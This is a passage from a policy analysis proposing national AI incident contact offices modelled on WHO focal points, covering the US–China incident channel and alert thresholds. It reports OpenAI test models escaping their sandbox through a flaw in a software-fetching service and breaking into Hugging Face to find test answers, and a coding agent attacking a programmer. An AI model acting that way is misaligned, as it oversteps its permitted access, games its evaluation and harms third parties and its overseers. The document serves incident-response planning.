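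An AI system run by a company in one country had entered a government computer in another. This is among the most important kinds of events for governments to tell each other about quickly, even though the data in this case seem to have been mostly harmless. Because the incident caused no injury, SB 53 would probably not have required a report to California unless the model had also deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a higher risk of catastrophe. None of the laws above would clearly have required anyone to notify the Australian government.

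Article 9 of the IHR, which covers health risks that a state sees abroad, addresses the equivalent problem in health. An AI version would have required the US government to share what it knew about the Medicare incident within a day of finding out. The government would also have needed a way to find out, which means requiring companies to report incidents even when nobody has been injured.

### How the US–China channel came about

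The US–China channel would be the first agreement between the two governments to warn each other about AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed it on 20 September 2026, after talks in New York with China's vice premier, He Lifeng. Bessent described a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). China's state news agency reported only that the two had discussed AI issues. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 21 September, in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, that the Americans had kept controls on chip exports out of the proposal and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted.

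President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington ended on Friday 25 September. That afternoon, the summit appeared to have produced nothing formal on AI, and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) described it that way. The White House published the summit's results in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) late that night, and the Chinese government published its version the next day.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese texts announcing a channel for AI incidents. Each text covers the channel in one sentence, and the two sentences are nearly identical. The White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using Trump's preferred name for AI, super intelligence. China's State Council referred to "AI incidents" instead. Both texts also provide for a dialogue on risks and benefits, which would next meet "by"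 November in the American version and "in" November in the Chinese one.

The different names probably don't reflect a substantive disagreement. The White House said both governments had agreed to use "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), though the Chinese text keeps the ordinary term. The difference could still cause confusion in an emergency. If a mediocre model helps criminals shut down a port, an American duty officer might reasonably wonder whether that is a "super intelligence" incident.

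Berkowitz noted at the time that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each government would have to tell the other. Bessent returned to the subject on 10 November in remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the two governments had agreed to set up a direct channel to alert each other to "serious incidents". They also expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them.

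EconoTimes adds an important detail, that Bessent was talking about each government notifying the other of serious incidents involving its own models. The description of the channel had therefore changed twice in eight weeks:

| Date in 2026 | Who described it | Which incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 20 September | Bessent | Those that could affect national security |
| 25–26 September | Both governments | "SI incidents" or "AI incidents", without a definition |
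| 10 November | Bessent | Serious ones, involving the notifying country's own models |

In the IHR's terms, Bessent's November version includes a duty to notify but no right to ask. If the channel is only for reporting one's own incidents, and an AI agent that appears to run on an American model attacks Chinese hospitals, China must wait for the US government to notice and call. WHO's experience suggests that questions are at least as important as notifications, because WHO first hears of many outbreaks from someone other than the government concerned. The published texts do not bar either government from asking questions through the channel, but they do not require the other to answer.

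### Did the November round take place?

There is no public sign of a separate meeting. On 17 November, EconoTimes reported that the governments had not announced a date for the next exchange. Bessent had said that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen two days later would advance the dialogue.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour and talked about AI. According to the Chinese account in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither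 account mentions the incident channel.

Both governments may count the presidents' conversation as the November exchange, or officials may have met without publicity. But the governments were willing to publicise progress on trade. According to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), the Chinese commerce ministry announced that the two countries' new Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video on 13 November. If the AI channel had started working that month, somebody would probably have wanted credit for it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could announce something.

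### Who might pick up the telephone

By 17 November, neither government had publicly named an office, staff or threshold for the channel, according to EconoTimes. There are some clues in the history of the talks about which office might run it.

Economic officials are the obvious candidates. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* cited a Reuters report that Bessent would lead the American side in the AI talks with China. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry placed the first AI dialogue under the existing mechanism for economic and trade consultations and promised to follow up through that mechanism.

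One advantage of this arrangement is that these officials meet often and have produced results. But a finance or commerce ministry has little experience of tracing network intrusions at night, and the arrangement may expose the AI channel to disputes about tariffs. Ng reports that the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Still, the talks have so far continued despite at least one serious disagreement. The US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Trump and Xi still met and talked about AI.

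Different offices led the first governmental dialogue on AI between the United States and China, held in Geneva in May 2024. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States, and the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led for China, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*. China's science, planning, internet and industry agencies played supporting roles, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

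The American delegation consisted mainly of technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Geopolitechs suggests this was because China treated the dialogue partly as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, as it had treated climate talks, while the Americans saw it as a specialised channel for managing risk. Such a mismatch would be a bigger problem on an emergency line than in a meeting, because an engineer trying to explain a runaway agent might reach a diplomat who could only pass the message on.

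The Geneva channel didn't survive the change of US administration in January 2025, which Asia Society attributes mainly to how the channel was staffed. WHO's rule that a focal point must be an office rather than an individual addresses a smaller version of this problem, in which one official leaves and nobody reads the mailbox. A channel that belongs to a particular Treasury secretary and a particular vice premier could disappear just as easily. Giving it to permanent staff, with a shared number and a written procedure, would make it less likely to lapse by accident when the next administration takes over.

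Wu reports that the two governments also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications. Calls on the existing military link have gone unanswered when relations were bad, which is a reason not to rely on the same line for AI alerts. A separate civilian contact would give a worried official someone to call without involving a defence minister.

### What outside experts have proposed

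Much of the published advice concerns the threshold for sending an alert. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments, before the September talks, to establish a way to define urgent safety concerns. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued that the two governments have not agreed which incidents call for a warning, or what each should do after receiving one. Until they agree, one of them might mistake a technical accident for an attack.

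LaRoche's worry seems well founded. If an American AI agent escapes from a test and starts probing Chinese power companies, the traffic could look like the start of a cyber operation. A call within the hour might prevent retaliation, but only if the recipient believes the explanation. With a shared definition, the American duty officer would call sooner, without having to decide alone whether the incident qualified, but the explanation would be no more credible.

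Several experts would start by giving the United States and China some experience of dealing with each other. Kelly and colleagues, at the Institute for Security and Technology, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested beginning with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, and warned that distrust could hinder even this. Samm Sacks of New America told ThePrint that a channel for sharing observations and jointly monitoring incidents would be an important starting point.

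The focal points' record supports this approach. Police contact points have reason to answer their email because they handle real requests, and officials who trained together on WHO's early course particularly valued meeting their counterparts. A US–China line reserved for catastrophes might go unused for so long that the staff who answer it no longer remember what it is for. A monthly exchange about minor incidents would show both governments that the number works and teach them what an ordinary message looks like.

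The drawback of routine exchanges is that a rival learns something about a developer's weaknesses from each report of a minor incident, and both governments want their companies to win. In September, Bessent argued for openness between the world's two leading AI powers. In November, he described some Chinese models as dangerous and said that attackers were using them. Each government would presumably prefer to receive more reports than it sends.

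Other proposals cover more than two countries. In TIME in December 2025, Jon Truby called for a contact point in every country, open 24 hours a day, as part of a UN system. His proposal most resembles the focal point network. It would have given Australia a number to call about the Medicare incident, and it would include countries that build no advanced models but could still become victims.

The obvious objection to a universal network is cost. Governments like Vanuatu's, which already struggles to staff its cyber contacts, would have to keep another line open for calls that may never come. Letting those same cyber contacts receive AI alerts would avoid most of this cost. A harder problem is that the United States and China would have to answer every other country's questions. They have not yet published rules for answering each other's, so it isn't obvious why they would agree to this.

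The two approaches could still support each other. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, told the Associated Press that the US–China mechanism "sets a precedent that other countries may follow". If Washington and Beijing agree on a definition and a message format, a wider network could adopt them without years of negotiation. But the two governments might also decide that a private line is enough and lose interest in a wider network.

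### Nobody has WHO's job

Even if every country had an AI contact point, the network would still need a central organisation. No international organisation has duties for AI like those WHO has for health, which include receiving notifications, asking governments about unofficial reports and warning other countries.

Several organisations do small parts of the job. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs maintains and tests the directory of cyber contacts, but it doesn't collect or assess reports from governments. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor that gathers AI incidents largely from news coverage, much as WHO scans the internet for outbreaks, but governments have no duty to reply if the OECD finds something alarming. National AI safety and security institutes compare testing methods in their own network, which China has not joined. The UN's scientific panel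 on AI, created in 2025, summarises research for governments and has no emergency function.

One reason to have a central body receive alerts is that each country would then need only one arrangement, with that body. If every pair of the UN's 193 members needed a separate arrangement, there would be 18,528 of them (193 × 192 ÷ 2). Most pairs would never use theirs, since most countries have no frontier developers, but even the pairs that include the United States or China number 383.

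A receiving body can also ask questions that an individual government might not dare to ask. Suppose a newspaper reports that someone has stolen the weights of a leading Chinese or American model, and its developer refuses to comment. A small country that depends on trade with both powers may hesitate to demand an explanation from either. In an outbreak, WHO would send a verification request on everyone's behalf, but no organisation has the right to send one about a stolen model.

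## What should a national AI incident contact office copy, and what must it change?

A national AI incident contact office could copy most of a focal point's organisation, but it would have to get its facts from private companies and would need faster procedures. Focal points have 24 hours to answer WHO, while the AI office might have only minutes to act. It could start work before any international body exists to receive alerts, by exchanging them directly with its counterparts abroad.

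### What to copy

WHO requires a contact point to be an office rather than a person, and the lapse of the 2024 Geneva channel on AI suggests that this rule is worth copying unchanged. An AI office needs a shared telephone number and mailbox, at least three trained officials and a written procedure that their successors can follow.

An on-call rota suits most focal points but would often be too slow for AI incidents. The cheapest solution is to have a centre that is already staffed overnight, such as a national cyber emergency team, answer the AI line and wake a specialist.

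The duty officer also needs the power to send a short first alert without clearance. In the 2019 survey, 41% of focal points said a lack of authority affected how promptly they notified WHO, and the 2024 amendments left open who approves a notification. A first alert might read: "A developer in our country has found a copy of an advanced model's weights on a server at this address. Please ask the hosting company to preserve the server and block outgoing transfers. We don't know who took them. We will write again by 07:00."

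The first message leaves out the developer's name, the thieves' method and any guess about who was responsible. Other ministries would most want to review those details, and they can do so before the second message is sent.

*The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, an online forum post, argues that technical experts should work out what happened and how far it could spread, but that officials should decide whether to halt access to a model or warn foreign counterparts, because those choices have legal, economic and security consequences. This seems right for halting access, but ministers can make most of the decision about warnings in advance. They can list the kinds of incident that justify a first alert and the countries that should get one, so that the duty officer only has to judge whether an incident is on the list. A named senior official should take responsibility for these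 alerts, so that fear of blame doesn't delay the duty officer.

The office should have two ways to receive messages, and testers should check each one separately. In Exercise Crystal, WHO reached 99% of participants by email but only 64% by telephone. Counting an office as reachable if either method worked would have hidden almost all of the telephone failures. The two channels shouldn't run on the same network, because an attack that takes down a ministry's email may take down its internet telephones too.

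*The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* raises the question of who keeps governments in contact if normal lines are compromised. TIME's *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency* proposes authenticated analogue methods, such as radio. Few small countries would want to maintain a radio room for this, but most could afford a satellite phone.

Test calls should come unannounced and at night. An office that answers only 60% of night calls has a 13% chance of answering four in a row (0.6⁴), so four tests a year would expose most weak offices. Some calls should include a question the duty officer can't answer alone, such as whether a particular developer has noticed anything unusual that day. That would show whether the office can reach the company as well as answer the phone.

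The tester should publish the results for each country, which PAHO does not do for its focal points. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which sets out criteria for rating countries' incident reporting, already gives credit for published records of how officials handled specific AI incidents. Publishing the results would also show attackers which offices miss calls, so it may be wise to delay publication by some months.

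Links to other ministries probably matter even more for AI than for health, where an outbreak at least looks like a disease. According to a TIME article quoted in Naked Capitalism's *AI and Systemic Risk* (2025), an AI emergency would probably look like an ordinary outage or security failure at first, and people might realise only later that AI had played a part. The first person to notice could work for a bank, an electricity company or an ambulance service. Only 6% of focal points in the 2009–2010 survey received data from energy agencies. An AI office should exchange night-time phone numbers with the bodies that supervise such services, and hold an exercise with them before it needs their help.

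Some incidents would not show up there either. Gomez and Machado point out in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that intelligence agencies and journalists uncovered some state-run influence campaigns that developers' systems had not detected. The office therefore needs a contact in an intelligence agency, and someone on its staff should read the news.

Before anyone sends a real alert, governments should also agree on what the recipient may do with it. In 2019, 53% of focal points said concern about how WHO would use their information affected how promptly they reported. The concern is even more reasonable for AI, because the recipient may be a commercial and military rival. An agreement could let recipients protect their own systems and warn companies that need to act, but bar them from publicly naming the developer for a fixed period or using the alert in a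 trade dispute. It could not stop a rival's intelligence service from reading the alert, so the sender should write every first alert assuming it will leak, which is another reason to keep it short.

### The developer has the facts

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows the kind of incident an AI office would face. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off the safety filters that normally stop them. The models' isolated environment was connected to the outside only through a service that fetched software. They found an unknown flaw in that service, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, which they had reasoned might hold the answers to the test.

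Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's staff to suspicious activity on 27 June, two weeks before the attack. On-call staff traced it to AI agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and decided the test did not need to stop. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack.

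Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down without knowing whose models were responsible. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* (James, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI took ten days to tell the company. For several days, then, Hugging Face did not know the source of the attack, and OpenAI had evidence of the source that it had not connected to the attack. A government office that could question only other departments would have learned nothing useful.

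An official from California's emergency office told a hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the state law SB 53, Mission Local reports. OpenAI talked to law enforcement and other authorities, a spokesperson told Bloomberg, but the company could choose when and how much to tell them.

An AI office needs named contacts inside the companies. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that developers and a US government agency each have "incident points of contact". A developer could report by calling a 24-hour telephone line or by sending a standard form to a mailbox monitored day and night. The form would describe what led to the incident, its effects and what the developer has done about it. The developer would have to report immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering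 the incident.

Ortega borrowed these features from other dangerous industries. Operators of American nuclear plants, for example, must notify their regulator within one to 24 hours, depending on how serious the event is.

The proposal also has an unusual definition of an incident, which is any event that weakens a claim in a developer's "national security case". The developer would have to write this case, a structured argument that a model does not endanger national security, before releasing the model. Suppose a developer has claimed that users cannot get around its model's safeguards, and a criminal then does so to prepare an attack on the electricity grid. The developer's duty engineer can see that the claim has failed without estimating how much damage might follow. Ortega admits that developers would have a reason to claim as little as possible. One remedy is for the agency to review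 each case before release.

The proposal has two gaps that matter for a contact office. First, it covers only publicly released models, so it might have missed the Hugging Face break-in, which began in an internal test. Second, the agency can investigate only once the immediate threat is over. In Ortega's invented example, the agency uses this power 20 days after the first report, which is too late for a foreign government that calls during an attack.

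At night, the office could have a narrow right to answers. The law might require a developer's contact to tell it within an hour whether the incident is still going on, whether the company can stop it, who else may be in danger, and what other countries should look for. The contact could answer "We don't know yet", as long as they called back.

Stronger powers may be necessary in a serious emergency. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has recommended that UK officials be able to compel technology companies to share information and to restrict public access to their models. TIME suggests such powers could also suit countries with limited jurisdiction over AI companies. They would probably work best in countries where the company has staff or valuable customers, because a company with neither could ignore the order.

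Another body can later investigate who knew what and when, but it will also need legal powers. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the break-in with OpenAI's permission. According to Mission Local, OpenAI limited them to an 18-day period, although it had detected irregular activity in May. They agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated or fixed the problem.

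The 27 June decision also suggests that developers need an informal way to raise concerns, like consultation under Article 8 of the IHR. The on-call staff had just decided that the test could continue, so they were unlikely to file a formal incident report. They might have mentioned the test to a government contact they already knew, who might have asked whether the agents could reach the internet.

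### Secrets, speed and forged voices

Some of the facts will be secret for good reasons. A description of how thieves got past a developer's defences would help both other security teams and other thieves. California lets developers submit incident reports confidentially and exempts the reports from its public records law. Before passing one on, officials must consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security, according to the copy of SB 53 published by CounselStack. These rules should make developers more willing to write frankly, but they also give cautious officials several reasons not to share a report.

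An AI office could write two versions of each alert. One would tell every recipient how to protect itself, and the other would contain the sensitive details and go only to governments that have agreed to protect them. The office should decide in advance which details go in each version, since arguing about it during an attack would take longer than writing the alert.

The office's technical staff should also find out, before an emergency, which AI models will help them analyse attack logs. When Hugging Face wanted to analyse the logs of the attack, Anthropic's models refused, according to James, so the company used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model. A government team would probably prefer a model it could run on its own computers, because the logs may contain secrets.

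Speed is a harder problem. *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (Axios, 2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from a weekend. Spread evenly over 48 hours, that would be about six a minute, and the real pace was probably faster at times. Telephone calls between governments can't keep up, and Hugging Face's own defenders had to stop the attack. An AI office is more useful for warning the next victim, or for assuring a worried government that an attack appears to be an accident. This case had other victims to warn. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents had also got into the systems of a customer of another company, Modal Labs, and into a user's account at a third service.

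Calling governments one by one also takes too long. At ten minutes a call, a duty officer needs five hours to reach 30 countries. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests adapting CRITIC, the system the United States has used since 1959 to send urgent security warnings to the president and other top officials. The National Security Agency ran an automated network that delivered each warning to all of them at once and gave it priority over less urgent messages. An AI office could send one alert to every counterpart simultaneously, then telephone only the countries that need to act immediately.

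Recipients will need to know that an alert is genuine. Software can now imitate a familiar voice, so recognising the caller proves little. A forged alert could lead a hosting company to cut off an innocent customer, or one government to believe that another had attacked it, and a forged message that the danger has passed could be worse.

The simplest defence against a forged call is to hang up and call back on the number in the official directory. This takes a few minutes and works only if the directory is correct, and WHO's European exercise found many dead numbers in WHO's own directory. Offices can also exchange code words in person and digitally sign written messages so that recipients can check who sent them. An office should confirm a drastic request, such as disconnecting a data centre, over a second channel before acting, but it can act on a request to watch for suspicious traffic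 without waiting for confirmation. Occasionally, a night test should be a forged call, to check whether the duty officer calls back.

### Most offices will mainly receive alerts

Any country can have an outbreak, so every focal point may one day have to notify WHO, but few countries host frontier AI developers. A typical AI office may never have to report the theft of a model developed in its own country, and will mostly deal with warnings about models built in other countries.

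The office's most valuable resource is an up-to-date list of the people who run the country's hospitals, banks, power companies and telephone networks at night. It also needs a plan for each likely type of alert. Without one, a duty officer who learns that an AI agent is attacking power companies can only forward the message. The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, notes that California, New York and the European Union now require incident reports but that "reporting is not response". *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) also argues for comprehensive response protocols.

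A few named officials, reachable through the national cyber team's telephone number, could do this work. A country that hosts frontier developers also needs a desk staffed around the clock and on-call technical staff who can understand what a developer tells them.

Offices that mainly receive alerts should also be able to ask the host country's office questions, since victims may notice an incident before the developer does, as Hugging Face did. Host countries would also benefit, because a developer usually can't see what happens to a stolen model after it leaves the company's systems, and a hospital in another country might be the first to find out.

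### Which incidents are worth an alert?

An office that is allowed to send alerts without clearance needs clear rules for when to send them. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) develops eight criteria, arranged as a flowchart, for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response.

Assessors first ask whether AI helped cause the incident and whether the incident belongs to an excluded field, such as military use. Three kinds of event then require immediate escalation, even without confirmed harm: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control over a model. For other incidents, assessors look for a pattern of related cases and rate the harm on a five-level scale. They also consider whether the harm is spreading across borders, whether it is reversible, and whether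 a near miss has revealed a danger to others. The result is "escalate" (countries need to coordinate), "alert" (they should share information or offer support), or "discard".

Gomez and colleagues then applied the criteria to ten incidents:

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage in several countries | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised fake images of real people, about 6,700 an hour at the peak | Escalate |
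| About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence funded fake news made with AI | Escalate |
| A pro-Kremlin network planted disinformation in AI training data | Escalate |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left a database exposed | Alert |
| An AI coding agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert |
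| Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, with no confirmed role for AI | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |

Of the five escalated cases, only the espionage campaign justifies waking someone. The other four involve harm that built up over many separate interactions or publications. They may be just as serious, but an expert can assess them during working hours. If an office sent everything through its emergency line, its duty officers would soon expect most calls to be able to wait.

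The criterion about AI's role could delay urgent alerts. Discarding the ricin case is easy to defend, since the police had already stopped the alleged plot. But if hospital networks in four countries fail within an hour, nobody may know for days whether an AI system was responsible. A night duty officer who has to establish this first will send the alert too late. A credible suspicion should be enough, as long as the alert describes it as one. Under Annex 2, health officials can notify WHO of a pneumonia cluster before a laboratory has found the cause, and an AI office needs the same freedom.

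The argument for reporting stolen weights immediately is stronger. Gomez and colleagues would escalate an event before anyone confirms harm if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can observe both the event and its consequences. Theft of weights can meet all three conditions. Gomez and colleagues compare such events to smallpox and the other diseases that states must always notify under Annex 2. By contrast, most triggers in the EU AI Act and SB 53 apply only after harm has occurred.

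None of the ten incidents was a theft of weights, though, so the exercise did not test this rule. The researchers also assessed their own criteria and acknowledge that others might judge some steps differently. Two duty officers could easily disagree about the coding agent, for example. The researchers classed the case under loss of control, and a developer's loss of control is supposed to trigger escalation at once, but the case received only an alert. WHO's practice cases for focal point staff would therefore be worth copying.

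Thresholds that staff can check quickly would also help. Gomez and colleagues cite the EU's rules for financial companies, under which an incident's importance depends on criteria such as whether it affects more than 100,000 clients or lasts longer than 24 hours. A duty officer can check these by telephone, whereas a lawyer may need several weeks to decide whether an incident infringes fundamental rights, which is one of the tests in the EU AI Act.

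### Stolen weights at 02:00 on a Sunday

The following case is invented, and its times are assumptions. At 02:00 on a Sunday, a developer's security engineer finds that someone has copied a model's weights to a rented server abroad. The developer's incident contact calls the national AI office at 03:00. By 03:30 the duty officer has called back to confirm the caller's identity, asked what the company knows and written a short alert. Once the country where the server is located receives the alert, its AI office needs an hour to get the hosting company to block the server.

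The thieves intend to start copying the weights to a third country at 06:00. The files total two terabytes, so the transfer would take almost four and a half hours at one gigabit a second.

| Assumed time | Office that may send a first alert | Office that needs three ministries' approval |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday 03:30 | Sends the alert | Sends a draft to the interior, foreign and trade ministries |
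| Sunday 04:30 | The hosting company blocks the server | The interior ministry approves |
| Sunday 06:00 | The thieves can't reach the files | The thieves start copying |
| Sunday 09:00 | Sends a fuller message, after other ministries have reviewed it | The foreign ministry approves |
| Sunday 10:27 | Continues to help the foreign police | The thieves have a complete second copy |
| Monday 11:00 | Answers further questions | The trade ministry approves, and the office sends the alert |
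| Monday 12:00 | | The hosting company blocks a server that the thieves no longer need |

The alert goes out 90 minutes after the discovery in one country and 33 hours after it in the other. Most of the difference comes from the trade ministry, which is closed on Sundays. If all three ministries had somebody on call and reviewed the draft one after another, taking 45 minutes each, the alert would go out at 05:45. The hosting company would then block the server at 06:45, after the thieves had copied about a sixth of the files. If the ministries reviewed the draft at the same time, the alert would go out at 04:15 and the hosting company would block the server before the copying began. A government that insists on three approvals can still be fast, but it has to pay for three night rotas, and any request for changes would delay the alert.

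The developer's delay matters just as much. In Ortega's example, the developer calls six hours after discovering the incident, which would be 08:00 here. Even with the faster office, the hosting company would not block the server until 09:30, when the thieves would have almost four-fifths of the files. A developer that used Ortega's full 24 hours would call at 02:00 on Monday, far too late, and one that used the five-day limit in the EU's code of practice could wait until Friday.

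The government's deadline should start when the developer calls. If it started when the government finished its own assessment, as in Article 6 of the IHR, an office that was slow to assess the incident could still claim to have met it.

The case's assumptions favor the faster office. Real thieves might start copying at once, over a faster connection. At ten gigabits a second, the transfer would take 27 minutes, so they could finish before the developer had called anyone. The other government might also lack the power to have a server blocked on a Sunday. An early alert would not get the weights back, but it would still let other countries look for the stolen model and prepare for its misuse.

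### Would governments use the office?

If every message has to go through one office, a whole country can be cut off when that office's staff are busy or its telephones fail. The UK's rule that only its focal point writes to WHO may work when the deadline is 24 hours, but an AI office should not copy it. Police and cyber teams should keep calling the counterparts they know, and tell the AI office what they have done. Foreign officials who don't know whom else to call could still call the AI office. Different agencies might then give a foreign government different accounts of the same incident, so only the AI office should give the state's official answer.

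Security agencies will sometimes bypass the office whatever its rules are. They have their own links with allies, and if a foreign state has stolen a model, they may prefer to leave the server holding the files running and see who collects them. Cabinet members will also take over if an incident becomes serious enough. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an American exercise in which participants played the National Security Council's Principals Committee, a group of cabinet-level officials, and recommended a response to an AI crisis. An AI office can't compete with that committee and doesn't need to, because it would be most useful before such a committee meets and to countries that no intelligence agency would think of calling.

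One compromise would let a security agency delay a first alert for two hours if a named official gives a written reason. After that, the office would send the alert unless a minister extended the delay. Security agencies would probably demand a broader exception, and in many countries they would get it.

The last objection, that a state that wants to stay silent will do so, is correct, and better procedures would not have changed what China told WHO in January 2020. But letting the duty officer send the first alert makes it harder for a minister to prevent one. If an alert needs the minister's signature, the minister can stop it by doing nothing. If the officer can send it within half an hour without it, the minister has to hear about the incident in time and order the officer not to. Some ministers would still give that order, but it would create a witness and possibly a written record.

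AI incidents may also be harder to hide than outbreaks. Hugging Face detected the attack on its systems and published an account of it before OpenAI said anything. If the victim is in another country, the victim's government can directly ask the AI office in the developer's country about the incident. WHO's record with verification requests suggests that many such questions would be answered late or not at all. Governments could at least agree to publish a yearly list of unanswered questions, which WHO does not appear to do for its own requests.
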